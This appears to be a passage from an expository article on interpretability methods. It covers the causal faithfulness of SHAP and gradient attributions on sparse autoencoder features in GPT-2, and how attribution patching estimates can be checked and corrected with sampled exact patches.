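In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested gradient methods and Shapley values on the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics or words. The autoencoder in this study had 32,768 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small.

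The researchers trained probes to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. To measure causal effects, they changed the features inside GPT-2 and recorded its logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". A score could therefore be exactly right about the probe and still not match the effect measured in GPT-2, which may use the feature differently.

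For a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods agreed moderately to strongly with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 over 116 features. They correlated only weakly with the size of the measured effects (0.20 to 0.28), and had no statistically significant correlation with the direction of the effects (−0.16 to −0.03). Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right about the model.

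With a linear probe, Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient × input are mathematically identical here. The paper reports that four of eight tests with this probe were significant, but three of the four are the same result. Averaged over sentences, the score of feature $j$ is

$$w_j \times (\text{mean in the evaluated sentences} - \text{mean in the reference sentences})$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight. Both sets of sentences came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference in brackets is largely due to chance. Suppose a feature averages 0.30 in the evaluated sentences and 0.32 in the reference sentences. The score then has the opposite sign to the weight, although nothing about the feature's role has changed. This may be why the averaged scores failed to predict direction (−0.05), while the weights alone had a correlation of 0.41.

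In another test, the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. The scores identified the features that changed after an addition, with an AUROC of 0.792, but were barely better than chance after a deletion (0.520). Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Whatever the reason, scores for the features in a sentence are unlikely to reveal the effect of a missing word.

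### Selecting candidates and confirming them

These errors matter less if researchers use gradients only to choose candidates, which they then patch. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, attribution patching selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. The researchers then replaced these neurons' activations with those from an alternative version of the problem while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when both tasks belonged to the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5% when they didn't.

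The interventions confirm that the selected groups matter, and the comparison between domains shows that their effects are fairly specific. Neither result shows that every neuron in a group matters or that the other 99.9% are unimportant.

Patching the highest-scoring candidates can reveal false positives, but it can't find important components with low estimates. Someone who patched only the top 20 heads in GPT-2 would have missed the important head that attribution patching ranked 27th. In π0.5, where the estimates barely correlated with the measured effects, a shortlist based on them might have been little better than a random one.

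Patching a sample of other components helps with this and can also improve the estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components from across the range of estimates and shifted all the untested estimates by the sample's median error. They used the remaining running time to patch the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same running time only on the components with the largest estimates.

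The errors also tend to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts doesn't remove them. Zhang and colleagues measured each component's typical error on some prompts and used that error to correct the component's average estimated effect on others. On factual statements, this cut the error in the averages by 75% to 79%.

A random sample also helps estimate how much a search has missed. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. A researcher could patch the 50 with the largest estimates and 100 chosen at random from the other 974. If none of the 100 has an appreciable effect, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the 974 do, which could still be as many as 29 heads. Since some heads may compensate for others, the researcher should also patch candidates in groups. Repeating the patches with "cashier" in place of "lender" would test whether the findings depend on one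 contrast sentence.
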